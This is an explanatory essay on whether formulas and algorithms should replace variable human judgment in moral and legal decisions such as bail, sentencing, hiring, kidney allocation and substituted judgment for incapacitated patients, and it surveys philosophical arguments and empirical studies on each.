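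The philosopher MacIntosh argues that the values behind the rule of law require us to automate it, but he has second thoughts that depend on whether laws really are unambiguous rules that apply without controversy. A computer can easily enforce a speed limit, but before it can enforce "reasonable speed", someone has to turn the phrase into numbers or train a model on earlier decisions. Either way, the standard becomes a rule, and programmers or past judges make a choice the legislature deliberately left open.

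### The right to be heard

Even if a formula made decisions as good as the best judge's, some people would still object. For example, a defendant might have missed a court date because his daughter was in the hospital. A bail formula that counts missed court dates will count this one whatever he says, while a judge can listen to him and change her mind.

A hearing is valuable partly because it can make the decision more accurate, since the defendant may know something that isn't in his file. But many people think the state owes him a hearing even if he is unlikely to change the result. On this view, because the state is about to lock him up, it should treat him as someone who can give and answer reasons. That requires a hearing before a person who has the power to decide and is open to persuasion, so a form with a box for comments is not enough.

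The criminal defense lawyer who writes the blog Simple Justice accepts that noise is a real problem but complains that the sentencing experiments leave out advocacy. The judges read short descriptions with no lawyer arguing for the defendant, so we don't know how much of the variation in real courts comes from good arguments. This is a fair criticism, although some of that variation will come from bad lawyers, and nobody deserves a longer sentence because their lawyer was bad.

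A hearing also shows little respect if the judge is capricious. The English magistrates who contradicted themselves on duplicate bail cases weren't responding to anyone's reasons. When a defendant's freedom depends on the judge's mood, he has been heard, but what he said may have made no difference. Under a rule, he could at least dispute the facts that go into it. He could also campaign for lawmakers to stop counting absences for family emergencies, though that change would probably come too late for his own case.

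Supporters of discretion can answer that capricious judges are a reason to improve judging. A panel of three judges could listen to the defendant and then average their decisions. This would reduce noise by about 40% if the judges' errors were independent, but it would take three times as many judges.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Another argument is that somebody should have to answer for a decision that harms someone. Unlike a formula, a judge can explain a sentence, face an appeal and feel remorse about a mistake.

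In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years in worse health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts with great accuracy what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage. Sparrow thinks Brian is sensible but Adam is foolish, because anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, whereas the choice about the father is Adam's own, as is any remorse about it. Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person giving it, and that a machine has not lived a life.

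This argument is more convincing for a son than for a judge. Adam's choice is personal because the patient is his father, but a judge decides about a stranger, and a fair court tries to ensure that it doesn't matter which judge hears the case. Sparrow also doesn't defend noise. He thinks moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that Adam's options aren't all equally right just because the choice is personal.

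Since machines can't be responsible, Sparrow places the responsibility on the people who design or use them. He thinks there may be a strong reason not to use a machine when the stakes are high and these people can't foresee what it will face. Elsewhere he has argued that nobody could reasonably be blamed if an autonomous weapon, which selects its own targets, committed a war crime. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman disagrees, arguing that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to identify who is to blame.

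The accountability problem should be easier to solve for a bail formula, because identifiable people choose its factors and can defend or change them. They may still avoid blame if the judge points to the formula and the agency points to the company that built it. Human judges can also be hard to hold to account, because an appeal court that reviews one sentence at a time may never learn that most other judges would have imposed one half as long.

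### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection to autonomous weapons doesn't depend on whether morality can be put into rules. They argue that even if these weapons made moral decisions as good as a human's, using them would be wrong, because a machine can't act for the right reasons when it decides who lives or dies. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarizes this objection before disputing it.

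Purves and his colleagues imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. The war happens to be just, and he kills only legitimate targets. He does what a good soldier would do, but there still seems to be something wrong with sending him. A machine feels no hatred, but it doesn't kill for good reasons either. They treat this as a serious objection, but one that much better results could outweigh.

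Philosophical Disquisitions gives a hypothetical example of how much the results might differ. A soldier with sound moral judgment is slow and makes factual mistakes, so he picks the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine with no moral understanding does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier for his better reasons would mean 15 more attacks on the wrong target, which seems hard to justify to the victims.

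Real soldiers also act for bad reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is better than a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks we should ask only that autonomous weapons behave better than the average soldier, given how often soldiers commit war crimes.

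A judge who is harsher because she is tired isn't acting for the right reasons either, even if her sentence happens to be correct. With a sentencing formula, we can look at the reasons of the people who wrote it. If legislators added two years for violence because of the harm it does to victims, those two years have a good reason behind them, even though the formula doesn't understand it. Looking for reasons this way works less well for a trained model, because nobody chose its weights.

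### Why people object to algorithms

Many people dislike the idea of algorithms making moral decisions. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, the marketing researchers Dietvorst and Bartels suspected this was because people expect algorithms to maximize some measured outcome and ignore everything else, including whether the decision breaks a moral rule.

In the first experiment, about 700 people read about decisions at a health insurance company. On a five-point scale, they rated an algorithm an average of 0.83 points more likely than an employee to decide by maximizing. Another 700 people rated how likely they would be to switch insurers if the company started using an algorithm, from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). The average was 1.8 when the algorithm chose which customers would get advertisements, and 3.4 when it decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine. Across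 seven such decisions, people were more inclined to switch when the decision seemed more of a moral matter.

These answers might reflect a belief that algorithms make more mistakes. In two more experiments, with about 600 people in total, Dietvorst and Bartels therefore told participants that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. Participants considered decisions such as which of two groups a helicopter should rescue from a flood, and they again leaned more toward the human when a decision seemed more like a moral one. This suggests that accuracy isn't their only concern, but it's unclear what they took "accurate" to mean, because people who disagree about which group to rescue will also disagree about which choice is accurate.

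The last experiment used the decision about medicines and had about 1,600 participants, some of whom learned that the company would train its new employee or algorithm to maximize measured outcomes. The table gives the average likelihood of switching insurers, on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Who decides | No mention of maximizing | Trained to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

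The training made people like the employee much less but barely changed their view of the algorithm, presumably because they already expected it to maximize. This closed about half of the gap between the two. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that some of the remaining gap may exist because people still expect an employee to consider other things.

The participants were imagining an insurance company, and some may have assumed that the outcome it wanted to maximize was profit. Their objection also doesn't apply to every fixed rule. Giving a kidney to whoever has waited longest is consistent, but it isn't meant to produce the best outcome. And the scenarios didn't mention that two employees might decide the same claim differently, so the experiments don't show whether people would still prefer a human if they knew how noisy human decisions are.

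Public dislike doesn't show that a method is unjust. As Sparrow points out, the history of slavery shows that most people can be wrong about ethics. But public opinion matters because institutions need people's cooperation. Patients and their families might refuse to donate organs if they distrust the system that allocates organs. The experiments are also some evidence that people care about how a decision is made as well as how it turns out, which a comparison of outcomes alone would leave out.

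## The case against making every decision the same way

Some critics of uniform rules argue that differences across a whole system can be legitimate or useful, even if no single judge does better than a formula. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments*, an emeritus professor of psychology compares this variation to a mix of trees. The professor plants several kinds of conifer along a river so that one pest or disease can't kill them all.

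Kahneman and his co-authors agree that variation is welcome in some activities, such as reviewing films. The dispute is over whether moral decisions are more like film reviews or medical diagnoses.

### Reasonable disagreement

Before researchers can test a treatment on people, a research ethics committee usually has to approve the study. Committees sometimes reach different decisions on the same study. The UK's Health Research Authority has run more than twenty exercises in which it sent the same proposal to several committees. Over the years their decisions became more alike, but the reasons recorded in their minutes still varied widely, which a count of the decisions alone would not show.

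Edwards and colleagues argued in 2004 that only some of these differences are faults. A committee is at fault if it reads a proposal carelessly or has a conflict of interest. But committees can also differ because they weigh real considerations differently, and Edwards and colleagues doubted that there is a single moral truth every committee should reach. In *Research ethics committees*, McGuinness also denies that inconsistent outcomes are a sign of failure, and puts more weight on fair procedure.

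Suppose a clinical trial is painful and pays well. One committee approves it because adults may decide for themselves what risks to take. Another rejects it because the money will mostly tempt people who badly need it. Each could respect the other's reasons. Anyone who insists that they reach the same decision has to say which one is mistaken.

Moore and Donnelly (2018) argue in *The job of 'ethics committees'* that these committees should check whether a study complies with an established code, rather than whether it is ethical. Researchers could then read the rules in advance, and two committees reviewing the same proposal should usually agree. People would still disagree about what is ethical, but those who write the code would decide once for everybody.

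Variation between ethics committees is easier to accept than variation between judges. Researchers can revise a rejected study and try again, and no patient is entitled to join a particular trial. But a defendant who happens to get the harsher of two reasonable judges may spend extra years in prison, so the argument for treating like cases alike applies to her even if neither judge made a mistake.

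### Options that are on a par

People may reasonably disagree about a hard question because nobody knows the answer. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in some choices, though, there is no better option to discover. She argues for this in *Hard Choices* with a test that starts from two desserts.

Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. Perhaps they are exactly equal. To check, she adds whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it. If the two had been equal, the improved pie would now have to beat the sorbet, just as a small weight tips a balanced scale. But she may still find neither tastier. In general terms:

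1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.

Chang calls two options "on a par" when they are similar in overall value but too different in kind for one to be better or for the two to be equal.

In the kidney case, someone who can't say which patient has the stronger claim can apply the test by imagining that Patient B would gain an extra month of life. If they still can't say, the two claims were not exactly equal.

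A skeptic will say that one patient does have the stronger claim and we just can't tell which. An extra month wouldn't help us tell much better either. Chang's reply for the desserts is that the taster is the authority on what tastes better to her, so there is no hidden fact for her to miss. For other cases, she gives the example in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) of an appointments committee that studies everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks the committee has positive grounds for this conclusion and isn't merely short of information. This is less convincing than the desserts, because a committee can misjudge talent much more easily than a taster can misjudge what tastes better to her, and moral questions seem closer to the committee's question.

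Chang also has to show that options on a par are comparable. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly less creative in one respect than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so we can compare those two. One small change shouldn't make a comparison impossible, so we should be able to work back up the series and compare Mozart with Michelangelo too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this looks like the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, even though removing enough grains leaves no sand.

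That dispute matters little here, because if two sentences are on a par, can't be compared, or are a vague borderline case, a judge who picks either has made no mistake. Only the skeptic's view implies that one of two disagreeing judges must be wrong. But parity can justify only limited variation. Sentences of 3 and 4 years for the same file might be on a par, but sentences of 3 and 20 years surely are not.

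Parity also gives no obvious reason to reject a uniform rule. If neither patient has the better claim, always picking Patient A is not a mistake, and it treats similar patients alike. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang responds that ranking options that are on a par distorts their value. She wants AI systems to recognize hard choices and hand them to people, who would settle them by committing to one option.

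Commitment makes sense when someone chooses her own career, but it is harder to see why a doctor's commitment should decide whether a stranger gets a kidney. Chang's view also doesn't excuse judges whose rulings vary with their mood. In *Human in the Loop!*, she says that nothing about a hard choice itself ever justifies flipping a coin, and a judge who rules differently depending on the day of the week is doing something similar.

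### When everyone makes the same mistake

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman defend even arbitrary variation, at least in hiring and lending. If one employer arbitrarily interviews only people with purple shoelaces, everyone else can still apply elsewhere. If all employers use software with that same rule, people without purple shoelaces can't get an interview anywhere. Creel and Hellman call a system that decides for a whole sector an "algorithmic leviathan". The more common name for this situation is algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop.

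Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same rule, with the same 10% error rate, they all reject the same people, and one good applicant in ten is rejected by every employer.

| | Ten independent employers | One shared rule |
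|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions about good applicants | 10% | 10% |
| Good applicants whom all ten reject | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |
| Average bias² | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average noise² | 0.09 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last three rows count a wrong rejection as an error of 1 and a correct decision as 0. With independent employers, every good applicant faces an average error of 0.1, and the rest of the error is noise. The shared rule has no noise, but it is biased against a tenth of the good applicants, whom it always rejects. The error equation scores the two systems equally because it doesn't measure whether the mistakes fall on the same people. Even if the shared rule made half as many mistakes, every employer using it would still reject the same one in twenty good applicants.

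Real employers' mistakes are not fully independent, since many employers share prejudices. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. On average, its algorithms recommended against 41.8% of applications, which usually meant rejection. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed at all ten. If each decision had been independent, with the average chance of failure, only about 0.02% would have. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others. The researchers also reanalyzed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, and found that the pattern of rejections was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

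Some of the 4% may have applied for jobs that didn't suit them. When Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, each applicant passed at least one. With so many models, though, a weak candidate might pass one by luck. The records don't show who would have done the jobs well, so we can't tell how many of these rejections were mistakes.

Using different software may not solve the problem. In *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022), algorithms that shared training data reliably produced more uniform outcomes, so the same people tended to lose out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different language models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links their shared biases to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

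Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that calculations like the one above prove much less than they seem to, because they assume that employers hire everyone who passes. With 1,000 good applicants, the independent employers would hire practically all of them and the employers with a shared rule would hire 900, so the calculation gives the first system about 100 more jobs. If there are only 900 jobs, 100 people go without under either system. A runner-up can still find work under a shared ranking, since the next firm can hire her once the top candidate is taken. Varied rankings can also shut people out, since someone whom ninety firms all rank second may get no job if each firm has a different favorite.

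This is a good reply for jobs and kidneys, where the number available is roughly fixed. It doesn't work for bail, because a court can release everyone who deserves it, and a mistake about one defendant doesn't free a place for another. Appeals would also be less useful if both courts used the same formula, since the second would repeat any mistake in the formula. Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters whether the same people lose every time. A shared rule could leave the same 100 people without work year after year, while employers using different rules would spread unemployment among more people.

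Monoculture may also lower the average quality of decisions. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showed mathematically that firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model and concludes that the danger to overall welfare doesn't seem grave.

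Hedden and Raghavan accept that several equally good algorithms contain more information than one, much as the average of 29 psychologists' judgments beat a typical formula in Goldberg's data. But a single rule could combine all the algorithms and do at least as well as they do separately, if this works in practice. A single rule might also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the results come directly from one ranking.

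### Rules and changing values

A fixed rule preserves the values of the people who wrote it, or of the judges whose decisions it was based on. Many nineteenth-century courts treated a husband's violence toward his wife as a private matter. A formula fitted to their decisions would have treated it that way in every case. A human judge could rule differently and explain why, and other courts might eventually follow.

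Hedden and Raghavan describe a similar problem in hiring. A single algorithm tends to favor familiar kinds of candidates, so employers never learn whether unfamiliar ones would do well. In bail decisions, when judges differ, some release defendants whom others would have jailed, and we can see how many return to court. If every court followed one rule, nobody would learn whether defendants just past its cutoff for release would have returned.

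The comparison is weaker for questions of value. An employer who takes a chance on an unusual candidate soon sees whether it worked, but a judge who takes an unusual view of punishment can't learn from later events whether that view was correct. Dissent changes moral standards by persuading people, which takes reasons, so nobody learns anything from two judges who give sentences of 3 and 20 years without explaining them.

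Legislators can also change a rule, and the change then applies everywhere at once. Much of the progress on domestic violence came through campaigns and new laws, which would have changed a formula too. But officials who only apply a rule may get out of the habit of questioning it. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing *Noise* for Econlib, sees a tension in its advice to choose open-minded judges and give them tighter rules. He thinks tight rules might discourage open-minded people from becoming judges, or stop those who do from using their open-mindedness. After thirty years of a sentencing formula, few people may be left with enough experience of judging to say what is wrong with it.

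### Using chance on purpose

Institutions that want some of the benefits of variation could introduce randomness deliberately. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose this for goods that can't go to everyone who deserves them. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a good, meaning that they are owed it as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving each an equal chance respects both claims. Broome adds that it would be strange for a slightly weaker claim to count for nothing, so he recommends a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

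Suppose patients' claims to a kidney depend only on their chance of surviving after the transplant, and two patients have chances of 0.51 and 0.49. A rule that picks the higher number never gives the second patient the kidney, while a weighted lottery does so 49% of the time. But if the chances are 0.99 and 0.01, the lottery will give the second patient the kidney one time in a hundred. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that this result would be very unfair to the patient with the much stronger claim.

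Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to close cases. With 400 applicants for 100 places, the 50 strongest would get places outright, and the next 100 would enter a weighted draw for the other 50.

Researchers tested a related method on Swiss records from 2003, using models that predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year and so most needed help. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all the versions selected got a place, and people whom only some selected entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had picked them. With one type of model, about a third of the places went by lottery, and the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed hardly changed, falling from 64.3% to 64.1%.

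The lottery did so little harm because the model was not very accurate. Even without a lottery, more than a third of the places would have gone to people who found work within the year. If a hospital could predict survival accurately, more patients would die if it drew lots between those with clearly different prospects. The case for lotteries is therefore strongest when people's claims are nearly equal or nobody can measure them well.

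Human inconsistency also spreads opportunities around, but Jain and colleagues don't accept it as a substitute for a lottery. Nothing ensures that a tired official's mistakes favor people with stronger claims, and prejudice often concentrates those mistakes on the same groups. An open lottery has published odds that anyone can check. People who lose it know they lost by chance, while applicants who lose because of hidden noise are told that someone else deserved the place more.

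An open lottery is itself a mechanical procedure that gives everyone with the same claim the same odds, no matter who runs it or when. So someone who supports lotteries for kidneys can agree with Kahneman and his co-authors about noise in judges' decisions. Jain and colleagues oppose randomizing outcomes in criminal justice because each defendant is entitled to a decision on her own case.

### Who decides what is unwanted

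Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein can reply that they define noise as unwanted variation, so useful variation doesn't count. They therefore aren't condemning all variation, but their definition doesn't tell us which variation to remove. The spread of fifty judges' sentences is the same size whether we call it noise or disagreement. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of their book, argues that the definition lets them avoid asking what makes variation undesirable. It questions why, when lenient judges differ from average ones, the lenient judges are considered the noisy ones.

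Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives how much they expected similar expert judgments to differ, and the most common guess was 10%. When they tested insurance underwriters, the median difference was 55%. It is uncontroversial to call this variation noise, because a business has the authority to set its own aims and an insurer doesn't want a customer's price to depend on which employee handles the file.

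Nobody owns the courts in the same way. Most judges would presumably agree that their own moods shouldn't affect a sentence, so it matters how much of the variation comes from judges being inconsistent with themselves and how much from settled disagreement between them. A legislature has the best claim to resolve settled disagreement, but some have deliberately left the choice to judges. We could also ask what defendants would want before they know which judge they will get, though their answer would depend on the rule that would replace the judges' discretion. A defendant who faces an even chance of 4 or 8 years would gladly swap that for a rule that gives everyone 5, but not for one that gives everyone 8.

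## The case for correcting people with a model of their own judgments

We can decide which variation is unwanted by asking the people whose judgments vary. Most of them would agree that tiredness, ignorance and favoritism shouldn't affect their moral decisions. An algorithm that removed only those influences would hold people to standards they already accept, and the values behind the decisions would still be theirs. Goldberg's models of psychologists were usually more accurate than the psychologists themselves, which suggests that this approach can work for diagnosis.

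Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, apply the idea to kidney transplants. A surgeon told them about being woken at 3 a.m. because a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that such a surgeon could consult a model of his own judgments, fitted to hundreds of choices he had made in calmer conditions. If the model agreed with him, he could be more confident. If it disagreed, he would still make the decision, but he would have a reason to think again or call the ethics committee.

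### How to build the model

Researchers start by asking the public, doctors and hospital administrators which patient features should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They remove duplicates, add features that ethicists consider important, and check the edited list with new participants. In early surveys, almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant. The vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents.

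People are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. The researchers therefore show each participant pairs of patients whose features conflict. For example, one patient might have waited longer, while the other would live longer after the transplant. Participants can also choose to flip a coin, which helps the researchers identify differences that participants consider too small to matter. Nobody can judge every possible pair, so the researchers have to pick the most informative ones.

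A learning algorithm then finds the model that best predicts each participant's choices, and the researchers test it on choices it wasn't fitted to. Because the model uses features that people themselves named, participants can inspect their own models and see what drives the predictions.

At this stage the model predicts what someone would say, mistakes included. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want it to predict what the person would say if they were informed, clear-headed and impartial. To correct for ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and measure how much the answers change. They take this idea from Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

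To detect confusion, the researchers would describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature a lot of weight only when there are nine features, they may have been overwhelmed. To reduce bias, the researchers would leave out features such as race. They would then check whether the model still favors white patients over otherwise similar Black patients, as it might if it used postal codes, and correct for any difference.

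The last step is to combine the individual models into a model of a hospital's staff or the public. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave open how to do this, but the method can change the result. If two doctors' models each score Patient A 1 point above Patient B, and a third scores B 5 points above A, then A gets the kidney by majority vote, but B gets it if the scores are averaged.

Much of this is still a plan, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they haven't tested all of the corrections. The correction for ignorance seems the most convincing, because people can look at the missing fact and confirm that it changes their minds. The correction for confusion is less convincing, because someone who weighs a feature differently when they know more about a patient may be confused or may be responding sensibly to the context, and it is hard to tell which.

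### When the model and its owner disagree

Suppose the model that best fits a surgeon's past choices gives a patient 1 point for each year of life gained, 2 for each year on the waiting list and 6 for each young child. The surgeon now has to choose between two new patients.

| | Years of life gained | Years waited | Young children | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient C | 15 | 2 | 2 | 15 + 4 + 12 = 31 |
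| Patient D | 20 | 4 | 0 | 20 + 8 + 0 = 28 |

The model selects Patient C, but the surgeon selects Patient D. If she was tired and overlooked the children, the model's choice should override hers, and she would probably agree once someone pointed out the oversight.

But the weights are only estimates. If she gives each child 4 points rather than 6, Patient D scores higher, 28 to 27, and she hasn't contradicted herself. A gap of 3 points is weak evidence of a mistake unless the researchers know her weights quite precisely.

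She may also have noticed something that the model leaves out. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that having children might not count in a patient's favor if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. A model with no term for this would flag one of the surgeon's better judgments as a lapse. A model that removes a person's errors can also remove real moral distinctions, which is a practical version of the particularists' objection. Goldberg could use the patients' diagnoses to check which effect was larger, but no such record exists for the surgeon's choices.

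So neither the verdict nor the weights should automatically override the other. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a computational version in which researchers write the principles as an algorithm, compare its results with people's considered judgments, revise the algorithm and repeat.

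The surgeon could do something similar by looking at the pair again when she is rested. If she now picks Patient C, or can't explain why she preferred D, she should drop her original verdict. If she picks D again for a reason she would apply to other patients, the model should be changed. The test is imperfect because people can invent reasons afterwards or defer to a computer. It also takes time that a surgeon doesn't have at 3 a.m.

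### Letting the public break ties

Some patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a medical match. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors. A husband might give a kidney to a stranger whose sister gives one to his wife. A standard algorithm searches for the set of swaps that helps the most patients, and when several sets tie, it chooses among them arbitrarily. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2020) simulated using the public's moral judgments to break these ties.

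The researchers asked 100 people online which patient features should matter, and used the three most popular categories: age, health-related behavior and general health. Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These features make eight kinds of patient, and each participant judged all 28 pairs. The 30-year-old light drinker with no history of cancer was chosen in 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission was chosen in 6%.

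The researchers converted the choices into a score, p, for each kind of patient, using a standard formula for contests between pairs:

probability that people choose patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The most popular patient scores 1. A young light drinker with cancer scores 0.24 and a young heavy drinker without cancer scores 0.10, so the formula predicts that people will choose the light drinker about 70% of the time.

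The new algorithm found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that achieved that number, so it never gave up a transplant to help a more popular patient. Over five simulated years, both the standard algorithm and the new one matched about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, while the new one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular.

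Almost all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, who can only take a kidney from a type O donor. Pairs with easier combinations had about the same high chance of a match under both algorithms. Breaking ties substantially lowered the chances of a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood.

When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, the results barely changed, which resembles Dawes's finding that precise weights add little. But people also disagree about the order. The scores imply that about 30% of choices would favor the heavy drinker without cancer over the light drinker with cancer, yet the algorithm always ranks the light drinker higher.

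Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to respect this disagreement. The revised algorithm estimated how people's weights varied and drew a new set at random for each pair that joined the exchange, rather like a weighted lottery. On a scale from 1 (everyone who got a kidney was of the most preferred kind) to 8 (the least preferred), the median was 3.24 with random weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 when the algorithm ignored preferences. Some of this advantage is built in, though, because Freedman ranked the patients by the same kind of random weights that the new algorithm used.

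Neither version corrects a prejudice that most participants share, such as unfair harshness toward heavy drinkers. A model of a single surgeon doesn't correct such a prejudice either. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method can remove biases that people disown, such as racial preference, but not biases that they sincerely regard as good reasons.

Even a reasonable feature can have unfair effects. Awad and colleagues describe a hypothetical algorithm that gives priority to patients in better general health, and so disadvantages poorer patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. Leaving income out of the model wouldn't prevent this. Researchers can find such patterns in a model by running thousands of invented patients through it, which they can't do with a surgeon.

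Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants may not have represented the public, and they had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers want patients, donors and medical staff to help choose any weights that hospitals use.

### An adviser that applies your own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, extend the middle position to everyday choices. Someone who cares about animal welfare may still buy eggs from a farm that treats its hens badly, because nobody has time to research every farm while shopping. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine software that takes the user's principles, gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they fit. Its advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Given the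 same principles and facts, it always gives the same advice.

Users who don't have a worked-out moral theory could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would infer their principles from the answers. A panel of moral experts would also set fixed limits so that the software wouldn't help anyone kill or steal. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that these limits would occasionally be wrong, since killing can be justified in defense of others, but they think such cases are rare.

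They don't expect people to obey the adviser. Its advice would be useful because it shows people what their stated principles imply. For example, if someone claims to be a strict utilitarian, who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone, the adviser might recommend giving most of their income to charity. That person might then give more than before, or conclude that they aren't a utilitarian after all.

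The main criticism is that people don't have a fixed set of principles to enter. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that moral values shift with time and context, and that people partly construct them as they face each decision. On this view, people have no bias-free moment in which to report their "true" values. Liu and colleagues think this flexibility is often useful. For example, someone's views about policing might change after watching the video of George Floyd's murder, but an adviser set up before then would keep giving advice based on their old views.

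Users could update their settings, but they may not notice that their views have changed until they have followed some outdated advice. A model fitted to past choices also becomes outdated when views change. If a surgeon comes to think that waiting time should matter more, her next few decisions will look like errors. The designers could give recent choices more weight, but then a bad week would also have more influence on the model. The software would have to ask her whether she had changed her mind.

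Another worry is that people who rely on an adviser will get worse at moral reasoning. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope that people will use moral AI as drivers use GPS, to avoid mistakes they know they are prone to. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, use the same comparison as a warning, since constant use of GPS weakens people's sense of direction. They prefer an adviser that asks questions and lets people reach their own conclusions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider the danger overblown, but it seems to be a particular problem for their method, because modelling a surgeon's judgment requires a surgeon who still exercises that judgment.

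People may not want such advice anyway. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found in four studies with 2,604 participants that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser more often in the future than with a human one. But these were general-purpose advisers, and people might feel differently about one that applied their own principles.

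### Predicting what patients want

The middle position is easiest to test when a patient can't speak for herself. About a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make a key decision when one is needed, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Most people leave no written instructions, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* adds that existing instructions often don't cover the situation. A relative usually has to decide, and in many countries is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. The patient's own wishes therefore determine the right answer. People can disagree about whether a surgeon has the right values for allocating kidneys, but a patient has special authority over her own treatment.

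Relatives often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites research from 2006 in which their accuracy rarely exceeded 68%. *I Wish I Knew* reports that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand makes relatives less likely to say they don't know, but may not make them significantly more accurate. Relatives may also be substituting their own values for the patient's. A study of decisions about patients with dementia, which Psychiatric News covered in *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), found that relatives' values and assumptions seemed to influence what they recommended.

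The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics. Georg Starke and colleagues built the first version to use machine learning, which they describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. The algorithm predicted what treatment people would want after a cardiac arrest, and the researchers compared its predictions with those of the participants' actual relatives. It did as well as the relatives or better, according to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*

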